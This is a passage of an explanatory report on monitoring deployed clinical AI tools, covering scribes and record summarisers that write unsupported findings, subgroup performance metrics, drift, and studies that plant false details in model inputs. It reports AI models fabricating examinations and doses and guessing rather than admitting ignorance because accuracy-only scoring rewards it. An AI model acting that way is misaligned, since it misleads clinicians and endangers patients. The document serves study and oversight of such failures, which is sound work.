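# Monitoring deployed clinical AI for fabricated outputs and subgroup performance gaps

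## What is being monitored, and what counts as a failure?

Clinical AI is software that takes in information about a patient and returns something a clinician can use, such as a draft note, a summary, a marked-up scan or a risk score. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to check that a tool works once it is in daily use. Two failures are easy to miss. A language model can write statements that nothing in the consultation or the patient's record supports, which is fabrication (most papers call it hallucination). A tool that does well on average can also do worse for some patients, such as older people or people who need an interpreter, and this difference is called a subgroup gap.

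### The tools and who checks them

An ambient scribe records the conversation in the consulting room and drafts the visit note, which the clinician then reviews, revises and approves (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025, *AI Scribes in Health Care*). Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), who ran a scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis, mention two related uses of the technology in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. One is a record summariser, which condenses the notes, letters and results already in a patient's file. Usually the only person in a position to check the summary is the clinician using it, who reads it partly to avoid opening the file. The other is software that drafts replies to patients' messages for a doctor or nurse to edit and send.

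Image-reading tools take in an X-ray or a CT scan and return a finding, a marked region or a probability. Radiology tools made up about 76% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. A radiologist normally reads the same image, though some triage tools reorder the queue before anyone has looked at the images.

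Risk scores use data from the patient's record. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a risk score at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that predicts which patients will be hospitalised and prioritises chronically ill patients for follow-up by a nurse. A nurse who opens a high-scoring patient's file incidentally checks the score, but a wrongly low score doesn't prompt this check.

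### Sorting the errors in a note

Take an invented consultation. A woman of 34 telephones her doctor. For three days she has had burning when she passes urine, and she is going more often than usual. She has no fever. She takes 50 micrograms of levothyroxine a day for her thyroid, penicillin gave her a rash as a child, and her mother had kidney stones. The doctor prescribes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, at 100 mg twice a day for three days, and asks her to ring back if she gets a fever or back pain. The doctor never names a diagnosis. The scribe drafts this:

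> History: Three days of burning on passing urine, with frequency. No fever. Takes levothyroxine 50 micrograms daily.
> Examination: Abdomen soft and non-tender.
> Assessment: Likely urinary tract infection.
> Plan: Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for seven days. Call back if fever or back pain. Mother had kidney stones.

The soft abdomen is a fabrication, because the consultation was a phone call and nobody examined her. Real products also make this error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the three wrote up telephone histories as physical examinations. In one case the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash.

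The missing penicillin rash is an omission, a relevant fact that is in the source but absent from the output. The definition depends on relevance, because a note that left nothing out would be a transcript. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, similarly distinguishes faithful transcription from writing the record, which takes judgement about what can safely be left out. Researchers therefore use different standards for omissions. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything they would have included. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, list the facts that the transcript establishes and check which ones reach the note, a stricter standard than most clinicians would write to.

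A note that records seven days when the speaker said three has a wrong detail. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* has examples of both wrong details and fabrications in summaries of written records. One summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, which is a wrong detail. Others added follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the original note, which is a fabrication.

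The line between those two is partly a convention, because a wrong duration is also a statement that the source does not support. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) separates "addition" from "wrong output". *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination, including one that negates what the patient said. It uses "fabrication" for only one of four subtypes of hallucination. The note above has one addition under the first scheme and at least two hallucinations under the second.

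The mention of the mother's kidney stones is misplaced text. The patient did say it, but the scribe put it in the plan instead of the family history. People disagree about whether this is a failure. Fox and colleagues gave a panel of language models a sample of suspected errors and instructed it to reject any it could defensibly reject. The panel upheld 4.3% of the suspected errors involving misplaced text. One of the same models, instructed instead to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, upheld 88.5%.

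The doctor never said "likely urinary tract infection", but the symptoms and the prescription suggest it, and most clinicians would expect to see it in the note. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) sorts a note's claims into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as supported, while contradictions and claims with no inferential basis count as hallucinated. Under its rules, some claims can never count as inferences, including a specific drug, dose or duration with no equivalent in the conversation, or a test that nobody mentioned.

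On notes from 100 consultations, a language model acting as reviewer flagged 35.2% under a literal rule. It flagged 9.1% under a looser rule that counted inference as support, when it could also look terms up in a medical knowledge base. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The work comes from Augnito, a vendor with an interest in the lower figure, though the human result suggests that the literal rule was too strict. I worry more about a clause in the looser rule that accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the vital signs are normal.

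On a telephone call, a phrase like that describes an examination that never happened, even if the patient reports a reading from her own thermometer. The word "likely" matters too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy", which changes the meaning even though every word has some basis in the record.

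The review standard is the rule a reviewer applies to such cases, and it changes the count even in this one short note. A literal reviewer finds three unsupported sentences out of eight (the abdomen, the diagnosis and the seven days). A reviewer who accepts inference and records wrong details separately finds one. The rate per note is 100% under either standard, because the note has at least one unsupported sentence.

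### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose the patient misremembered her thyroid dose, which her doctor had raised to 75 micrograms last spring. The note's 50 would then match the conversation but be wrong, and a scribe that receives only the audio could not detect the error. A fabricated statement can also be true. The doctor didn't examine the patient, but her abdomen might well have been soft, as the note states. That statement would still be a fabrication, because nothing in the source supports it. The survey question that Taylor and colleagues used covers only information that is both inaccurate and undiscussed, so it misses fabrications that happen to be true.

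Sometimes it is unclear what counts as the source. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) played two scribes scripted encounters in which a Spanish-English interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. The recordings included both languages, so a note could reflect what the patient said or what the interpreter said. When the interpreter left out a child's wheeze, one scribe still included it.

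In another scene, the patient mentioned not hearing well, the interpreter left it out, and one note included "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. Rabotin and colleagues coded this as passing on the interpreter's error but acknowledged that it could be called a hallucination. Recoding the borderline cases lowers the counts to 9 and 11.

Most monitoring of text tools checks whether the output is faithful to its source, because this requires only the output and the source. Checking whether the output is true requires going back to the patient or to other evidence.

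### Scoring a prediction, group by group

For a predictive model, the reviewer compares each output with a reference label, the answer that counts as correct, such as a confirmed diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, a tool that flags hospital patients at risk of deteriorating is used on two groups of 1,000 patients each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deteriorated, flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 70 |
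| Deteriorated, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 30 |
| Stayed well, flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 90 |
| Stayed well, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate and are not flagged, out of all patients who do not deteriorate. The false positive rate is the share of that same group whom the tool flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate.

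| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | 44% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 88% | 88% |

The tool's accuracy and specificity show no gap between the groups. Its sensitivity is 10 points lower in group B, where it misses 30% of deteriorating patients, compared with 20% in group A, a 50% higher miss rate. Positive predictive value is 23 points lower in group B, mostly because that group has fewer deteriorating patients to find. If the tool had caught 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients in group B, matching its sensitivity in group A, its positive predictive value there would only have risen to 47%.

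Calibration asks something else, whether predicted risks match what happens. Among patients to whom the tool assigns a risk *p*, a share *p* should go on to have the outcome:

P(outcome | predicted risk = *p*) = *p*

Suppose the tool assigns a 65% risk to every flagged patient and 5% to everyone else. In group A, 67% of flagged patients and 5% of the rest deteriorate, close to the predicted risks. In group B, 44% and 4% do. The predicted risks add up to 194 deteriorations in group A, where 200 occurred, and 146 in group B, where 100 occurred. So the tool overstates risk in group B, and it also misses a larger share of the patients who deteriorate there.

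A hospital worried about missed patients should look at sensitivity first, while one short of nurses to answer alarms will care more about positive predictive value. Hospitals can't simply require subgroups to be equal on every measure. Mukundan and colleagues restate a known result that calibration within groups and equal average scores among patients with the same outcome generally conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. For text tools, the comparison is simpler to state, such as errors per note in visits with and without an interpreter.

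### Monitoring as against validation

Before release, a developer or hospital validates one version of a tool by running it on cases with known answers and deciding whether it is good enough to use. Between validation and release, the tool can run in silent mode, in which it runs on live patients but clinicians do not see its output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that puts each imaging model through silent mode first. After release, the system logs every input, output and model version, along with what the clinician did, and tracks performance and calibration by age, sex, and race or ethnicity.

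Monitoring has to lead to decisions about the tools being monitored. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ties the framework used at Stanford Health Care to choices about which tools to update, modify or switch off. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough for generative tools. It makes developers responsible for tracking changes in the software and hospitals responsible for monitoring safety in their own workflows.

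Clinical AI is hard to check in live use because the correct answer is often unavailable. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that reference labels often arrive late or never. Using the tool can also make the labels misleading: if a nurse visits a patient flagged as high-risk and prevents a hospital admission, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Clinician-written notes are also an unreliable reference for checking generated notes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

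Conditions can also change after release, which is called drift. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test used in its hospitalisation score. *A global log for medical AI* adds that the same shift in a more important input could have altered the score itself. Changes in the data and falls in performance therefore need separate tests, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats them separately.

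The vendor may update a language model or its instructions, and the hospital may change the record templates the model reads. Where a second language model (an LLM judge) does the checking, it changes too, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out. The fabrication count can drop after an update because the scribe has improved or because the judge has become more lenient. Re-running the judge on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled helps to show which happened, but only for the kinds of patient in that set, so clinicians also have to keep reading new notes.

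## Why do clinical language models make things up?

The note from the invented telephone consultation included an abdominal examination that never happened and seven days of nitrofurantoin when the doctor had prescribed three. Unsupported text like this can enter at every step of an ambient scribe's process. Designs vary, but a typical scribe transcribes the audio, then gives a language model the transcript, instructions and a note template.

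### From the phone call to the note

Suppose the line crackles as the doctor says "three days". A speech recogniser picks the words that best fit both the sound and the way people usually talk, so it may write "seven days", a common length for an antibiotic course. Unless the software also reports a confidence score for each word, "seven" looks as reliable as the rest of the transcript. The language model then copies it accurately into the note. Because the note matches the transcript, only the recording shows the mistake. Recognisers can also write whole phrases where there was only silence, which is a particular problem for people with impaired speech.

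The software also has to work out who is speaking. For example, a doctor may ask about back pain, and the patient's "mm" may overlap with the next question. The sound could mean yes, no or "go on", but notes about urinary symptoms very often contain "no back pain", so the model is likely to write that.

The template has a heading for the examination, but the call contains nothing to put there. In the notes the model learned from, this heading is usually followed by a line about the abdomen, which is usually described as soft. "Abdomen soft and non-tender" is therefore a probable continuation for almost any patient with these symptoms.

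*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a similar problem in a tool built for several hospitals in Taiwan. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers rewrote the instructions to forbid new values and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They eventually stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

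Other errors come from rewriting conversation in the style of a medical note. If the patient says that it's a bit sore low down when she presses, the scribe might write "suprapubic tenderness" under the examination heading, which presents her own report as a clinician's finding. If the doctor asks her to drop off a urine sample tomorrow, the draft might say "urine sample sent", because notes mostly record completed actions. A colleague who later reads the note could wait for a result even though the laboratory never received a sample.

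### From the record to the summary

Eight months later the same woman goes to an emergency department with palpitations, and a record summariser condenses her file. The file is long, so the software selects notes that look relevant, perhaps by date, type or similarity to the question. The letter about last spring's increase in her levothyroxine from 50 to 75 micrograms is a scanned page that the search cannot read, so the summary gives the dose as 50 micrograms. The notes the model received list that dose, and nothing in them shows that it is out of date.

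Limits on input length cause a different error. For example, a hospital letter might mention a suspected clot in the lung on its first page and rule it out on its fourth. If the software cuts the letter after three pages, the summary may list a suspected clot, or a clot if the model also drops the word "suspected".

Suppose instead that the search finds both thyroid doses. The model has to reconcile them, and "levothyroxine, recently increased to 75 micrograms" reads naturally. Nothing supports the word "recently", which matters here because too much thyroid hormone can cause palpitations, so a recent increase would be an obvious possible cause.

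The phone note is in the file too. If the doctor missed the errors in it, the fabricated finding of a soft abdomen is now part of the record, and the summariser can repeat it as a genuine finding from that date. A reviewer who checks the summary against the record will pass it because the two match.

### Why the model fills the gap

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages contribute to hallucination, which they define as a plausible falsehood. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

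Their argument about pretraining links writing true statements to an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. The share that it sorts wrongly is err_iiv (short for "Is-It-Valid"). The share of its own output that is false, err, then has a lower limit:

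err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly produce, and δ is a calibration error that pretraining tends to make small. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is negligible, at least 19% of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

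This holds even if the training text contains no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The state of one patient's abdomen on one afternoon is a more extreme case, because the training text doesn't contain it at all. An AI scribe gets most of a note right because it also has the transcript, which makes the correct words much more probable. When the transcript lacks the information, the scribe writes what usually appears in such notes.

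Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but common scoring methods reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

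OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts the older model ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

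A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with an experiment on four newer models. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with a check in which it answered twice, compared the two answers and declined if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated from the scores in the paper.

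| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave the check out.

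The proposed remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a nine-point penalty, that threshold is 90%. Stating the penalty didn't fix the overconfidence, though. Without the consistency check, all four models answered so often under penalties of three and nine points that they would have scored better by declining every question.

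In a clinical note, the equivalent of "I don't know" is a blank field or the words "not examined". A vendor that tunes its scribe only for completeness rewards it for writing "abdomen soft" when no one examined the abdomen, just as an accuracy test rewards a model for guessing a birthday it doesn't know.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the idea that language models guess. A student who guesses could have left the question blank, but the paper argues that a model can only generate text, and that rewards change only the style of that text. The SimpleQA figures seem to me a good reply for practical purposes, since one model declined 1% of the questions and another declined 52%. A doctor reading "not examined" doesn't need to know whether self-knowledge or style produced it. The objection is still a useful warning, because "not examined" is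 also generated text, and an AI scribe could write it after a real examination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives incentives a smaller role. It argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data make some hallucination unavoidable, and that bad scoring makes it worse. It also describes an incentive that better tests would not remove. The people who rate a model's answers during post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. OpenAI disputes that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Both positions can be right, because a model that declines whenever it is unsure will also hold back some correct answers.

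People disagree over what counts as a hallucination, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also mentions, and this affects how far OpenAI's argument applies to clinical notes. OpenAI's examples have an answer key, so a grader can mark a birthday wrong, but there is no answer key for the findings of an abdominal exam that never took place. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are mostly single factual questions and that their framework leaves out errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the response. Their argument explains why a model would tend to fill gaps, but doesn't show how much of the fabrication in clinical notes comes from this.

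### Planting a false detail

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested what happens when the input contains something false. They used 300 invented cases that physicians had checked, each with one made-up detail, such as a disease, sign or test. Six models handled every case under three conditions: default settings, a prompt with a warning, and settings that minimised the randomness in the model's choice of words. This gave 5,400 outputs.

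The models accepted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The warning, a single line saying that the information might be inaccurate, lowered the average from 66% to 44%. That is a drop of one third, though Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a co-author as saying that the warning cut errors nearly in half. For GPT-4o, the best performer, the rate fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. Reducing randomness made no significant difference.

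Many of the same researchers then tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. The study first appeared as a preprint, and the software vendor Respan lists it as a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*.

The newer model did worse by default and much better with a warning. GPT-5 can evidently treat a strange term as suspect, but it usually doesn't unless the prompt leads it to. This fits the incentive argument fairly well, though it could also just mean that GPT-5 follows instructions more closely.

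These percentages do not estimate how often a scribe fabricates. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the Mount Sinai study as unlike real-world use because the false details were deliberate. The study also counts summarisers that repeat a non-existent disease from the record together with those that add an explanation of it, although the first are being faithful to their source and only the second are fabricating. Even so, false details do reach these tools by accident, as when the crackle on the phone line put one into the transcript.

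GPT-5 seems to be the newest model with a published result on this test, but related studies have come out since. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a larger Mount Sinai study, announced in February 2026, that tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts. For some prompts, the researchers inserted one false recommendation into a real discharge note. According to Eyal Klang, a researcher on the study, the way a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct.

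Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They counted fabrications and also graded the answers by severity, because a clinician can do more damage by acting on an invented treatment protocol than by reading an invented citation.

### Training on clinicians' own summaries

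One obvious remedy is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on summaries that clinicians wrote. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which had to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. Two clinicians independently marked the errors without knowing which version of the model had written each summary, then resolved their disagreements.

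The untuned model produced 29 fabrications. The fine-tuned model produced 57 on the same task, though its summaries were more fluent.

| Type of error | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported detail | 10 | 16 |
| Contradicts the source | 8 | 7 |

The whole increase came from additions, while contradictions hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that clinicians normally draw on more than the account of the stay when they write discharge instructions, as the instructions to the reviewers mention. A clinician might tell a patient to keep an arm in a sling for six weeks because the surgeon said so on the ward. The training example contains the six weeks but not the surgeon's advice. After many such examples, the model has learned that good instructions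 include specific details that are missing from the input, so it has to make them up. Consultation notes could teach the same habit, since Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in every clinician-written reference note they audited.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite, that fine-tuning the same Llama model on discharge summaries reduces hallucination. But the summary-quality scores they highlight, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, measure how closely the output resembles a reference summary, so a model that had picked up clinicians' habit of adding outside facts could do well on both.

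They also describe earlier work by Hegselmann and colleagues, who substantially lowered factual errors by fine-tuning on summaries free of hallucinations. That supports the idea that the problem is the mismatch between the examples and their sources, not fine-tuning itself. Another result from Seethakantha and colleagues also supports this. The count fell to 15 after they used software to flag unsupported text in the model's own summaries, had the model revise them, and trained it to prefer the revised versions. All of this comes from small test sets and one kind of document, so the doubling may not carry over to an ambient scribe.

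### What a better model can fix

Models sometimes fabricate details even when they have the information they need. For example, a scribe that Fox and colleagues tested documented an examination that the clinician had just ruled out. Better models should make fewer errors like this. In a simpler example from Kalai and colleagues, two models were asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 gave answers of two or three across ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found one. A model that checked the transcript this way could correctly record that the urine sample was only planned, or that the patient had pressed on her own abdomen.

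However, progress isn't steady. In the discharge-instruction test, GPT-5 produced 36 fabrications, while the much smaller untuned Llama model produced 29. Errors can also become harder to spot. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* found few invented drugs or references. A more typical error was a suggestion to give zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis but isn't recognised in cancer care. Three of the four experts called the suggestion incorrect, and only one called it a hallucination.

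When a model lacks information, changing what it receives can matter more than changing the model. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compared five ways of setting up GPT-5 to assign procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. Two set-ups produced 105 and 51 codes that either did not exist or were real but used with the wrong meaning, while the other three produced between two and eight each.

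For the phone consultation, the scribe's input could state that the visit was by telephone, and its template could drop empty headings. The speech recogniser could flag the uncertain word so that the draft prompts the doctor to confirm the length of the course. The summariser could list the scanned letter as unread. No model could recover the "three" from the crackle or the new thyroid dose from a page it never received, but a good one could show where information is missing.

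The model should also leave a gap when a doctor examines a patient without speaking. Like the phone call, the recording contains no evidence of an examination, so only the doctor can supply the finding. An error already in the record is harder to handle because nothing is visibly missing. If the record wrongly states that the patient's abdomen was soft, the sentence looks like any other finding, and little in the same file would help even a more capable model detect the error.

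## How often do deployed tools fabricate?

The published fabrication rates for two tools in daily use are almost identical, but one is a share of notes and the other is a share of statements. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians at the University of California, Davis, reported fabrications in 11.5% of the scribe notes they rated. At Mount Sinai, an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the statements in AI-written record summaries, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). A Mount Sinai summary contained about 60 statements, so the average summary had about seven flagged ones, while most of the rated UC Davis notes had no reported fabrication.

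### Tools in daily use

In the UC Davis pilot in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them in a short survey, usually on the day of the visit. They reported fabrications in 41 notes. In nine of those (2.5% of rated notes), they gave the fabrication one of the two highest severity scores, meaning it risked serious harm if left uncorrected. Including omissions and other errors, 19 notes (5.3%) had a problem that severe. One draft wrongly included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

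If the rated notes were typical, about 190 of the 7,545 drafts contained a fabrication that could have caused serious harm. But the median physician rated 11 notes instead of the 20 requested, and the missing ratings could have raised or lowered the estimate. The physicians also relied on their memory of the visit, which probably lowered the count. A doctor who can't remember whether the patient mentioned poor sleep is unlikely to report a sentence about it as invented.

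The Mount Sinai figures come from a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, which Yesil Science summarises. They studied a summariser built into the record software of Epic, a large US supplier, at seven hospitals. It produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. Their detector split each summary into statements to check one at a time. For example, "started apixaban in March for atrial fibrillation" might become three statements, about the drug, the date and the reason. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries, tested it on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671, which contained 40,452 statements.

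In the five-summary test, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements and disagreed on nine. An error rate of 3% matters when the result is only 12%. If the same share of disagreements applied to all the summaries, the true rate could be as low as about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, or as high as about 15%, if every one was a missed fabrication. Even at 9%, the average summary would have several unsupported statements. However, five summaries are too few to show how the detector handles unusual patients.

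The summariser used, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which is a little harsh because hospital records contain a lot of copied text. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that put duplication across successive hospital notes at 54% to 78%. Even if 78% of the Mount Sinai notes had been duplicates, the tool would have used at most about a quarter of the rest. This probably causes omissions, and perhaps also out-of-date statements like the old thyroid dose.

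The summaries also changed from one run to the next. Among 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. A doctor who checks a summary therefore can't assume that a colleague who regenerates it will see the same statements. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. That share seems high for a tool with about seven flagged statements per summary, although Yesil Science presents it as a sign of distrust.

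Stanford's pilot of a tool that drafts hospital-course summaries, which recount what happened during a patient's stay, had a more reassuring result. Eleven hospital physicians on one inpatient unit used the tool, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 10 weeks (TechTarget, *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*). Over 384 discharges, they used AI-written text in 57% of their final notes, and they gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries (epocrates, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout*, 2026). They reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few fabrications, and generally rated the summaries as low-risk (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*).

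Those ratings measure the harm a physician thought a draft could cause, so they leave out any fabrication the physician didn't notice. Stanford's tool may be better than Mount Sinai's. But software that checks 60 statements one by one will also find more than a physician who is trying to discharge a patient, and nobody has run both tools through the same review.

### How 1.5% of sentences can be a third of notes

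Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of tools that write such summaries. The lowest rate comes from Asgari and colleagues, who worked for Tortus AI, an AI scribe company. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 mock primary care consultations, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found 191 unsupported sentences, 84 of which could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

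A note in this study had about 29 sentences. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors fall independently, the chance that a note of *n* sentences has at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each sentence has a probability *p* = 0.0147 of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, then 35% of notes with *n* = 29 sentences would contain at least one. The share would be 14% for 10-sentence notes and 59% for 60-sentence notes. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that more than 98% of its sentences are supported, even though about one note in three contains a fabrication.

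Errors cluster, however, which lowers the share of notes affected. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences in just 25 notes. Even if the other 137 were all in separate notes, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could have had one. If the 191 sentences had come three to a note, only 64 notes (14%) would have been affected. The rate per sentence would be 1.47% in either case, so a hospital also needs to ask for the rate per note.

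The average also covers set-ups with very different results. One experiment with structured instructions produced nine unsupported sentences in 25 notes, and another produced three after several rounds of changes to the instructions. All of the AI-written notes came from the same early version of GPT-4, and clinicians wrote the notes in one of the 18 experiments, so 1.47% isn't the error rate of any product a hospital could buy.

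*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted by summary instead. GPT-4 summarised the records of 100 real emergency visits, and 42% of the summaries contained a fabrication. Most of the difference between 42% and 1.47% disappears once both figures refer to whole documents. Errors in the emergency summaries had an average harm score of 0.57 on a scale that went up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more.

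### An audit of three commercial scribes

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues shows in much more detail what scribes get wrong. They used 57 recorded UK primary care consultations, in which real clinicians saw actors playing patients, and 45 simulated US clinic visits. They also wrote 40 scenarios, 30 of which contained planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the products, Scribes B and C, received the audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote each note in two formats, which is why 142 consultations produced 565 notes.

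In the first stage, Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, checked every note for errors 12 times. Eleven passes each covered one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth covered anything else. The 12 passes found 13,678 possible errors. The model then dropped those it classified as unimportant, leaving 5,898.

In the second stage, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the cases where they disagreed. In the invented phone consultation, the soft abdomen would probably still count as an error, because nobody can examine an abdomen by telephone. "Likely urinary tract infection" probably wouldn't, because a reviewer could defend it as a fair inference from the symptoms and the prescription.

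The panel upheld about one in ten findings, 618 in total. Some of these were repeats, because two passes could find the same mistake. The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, though a different way of grouping the findings gives 352 to 529. The grouping doesn't affect the main result, which counts notes. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

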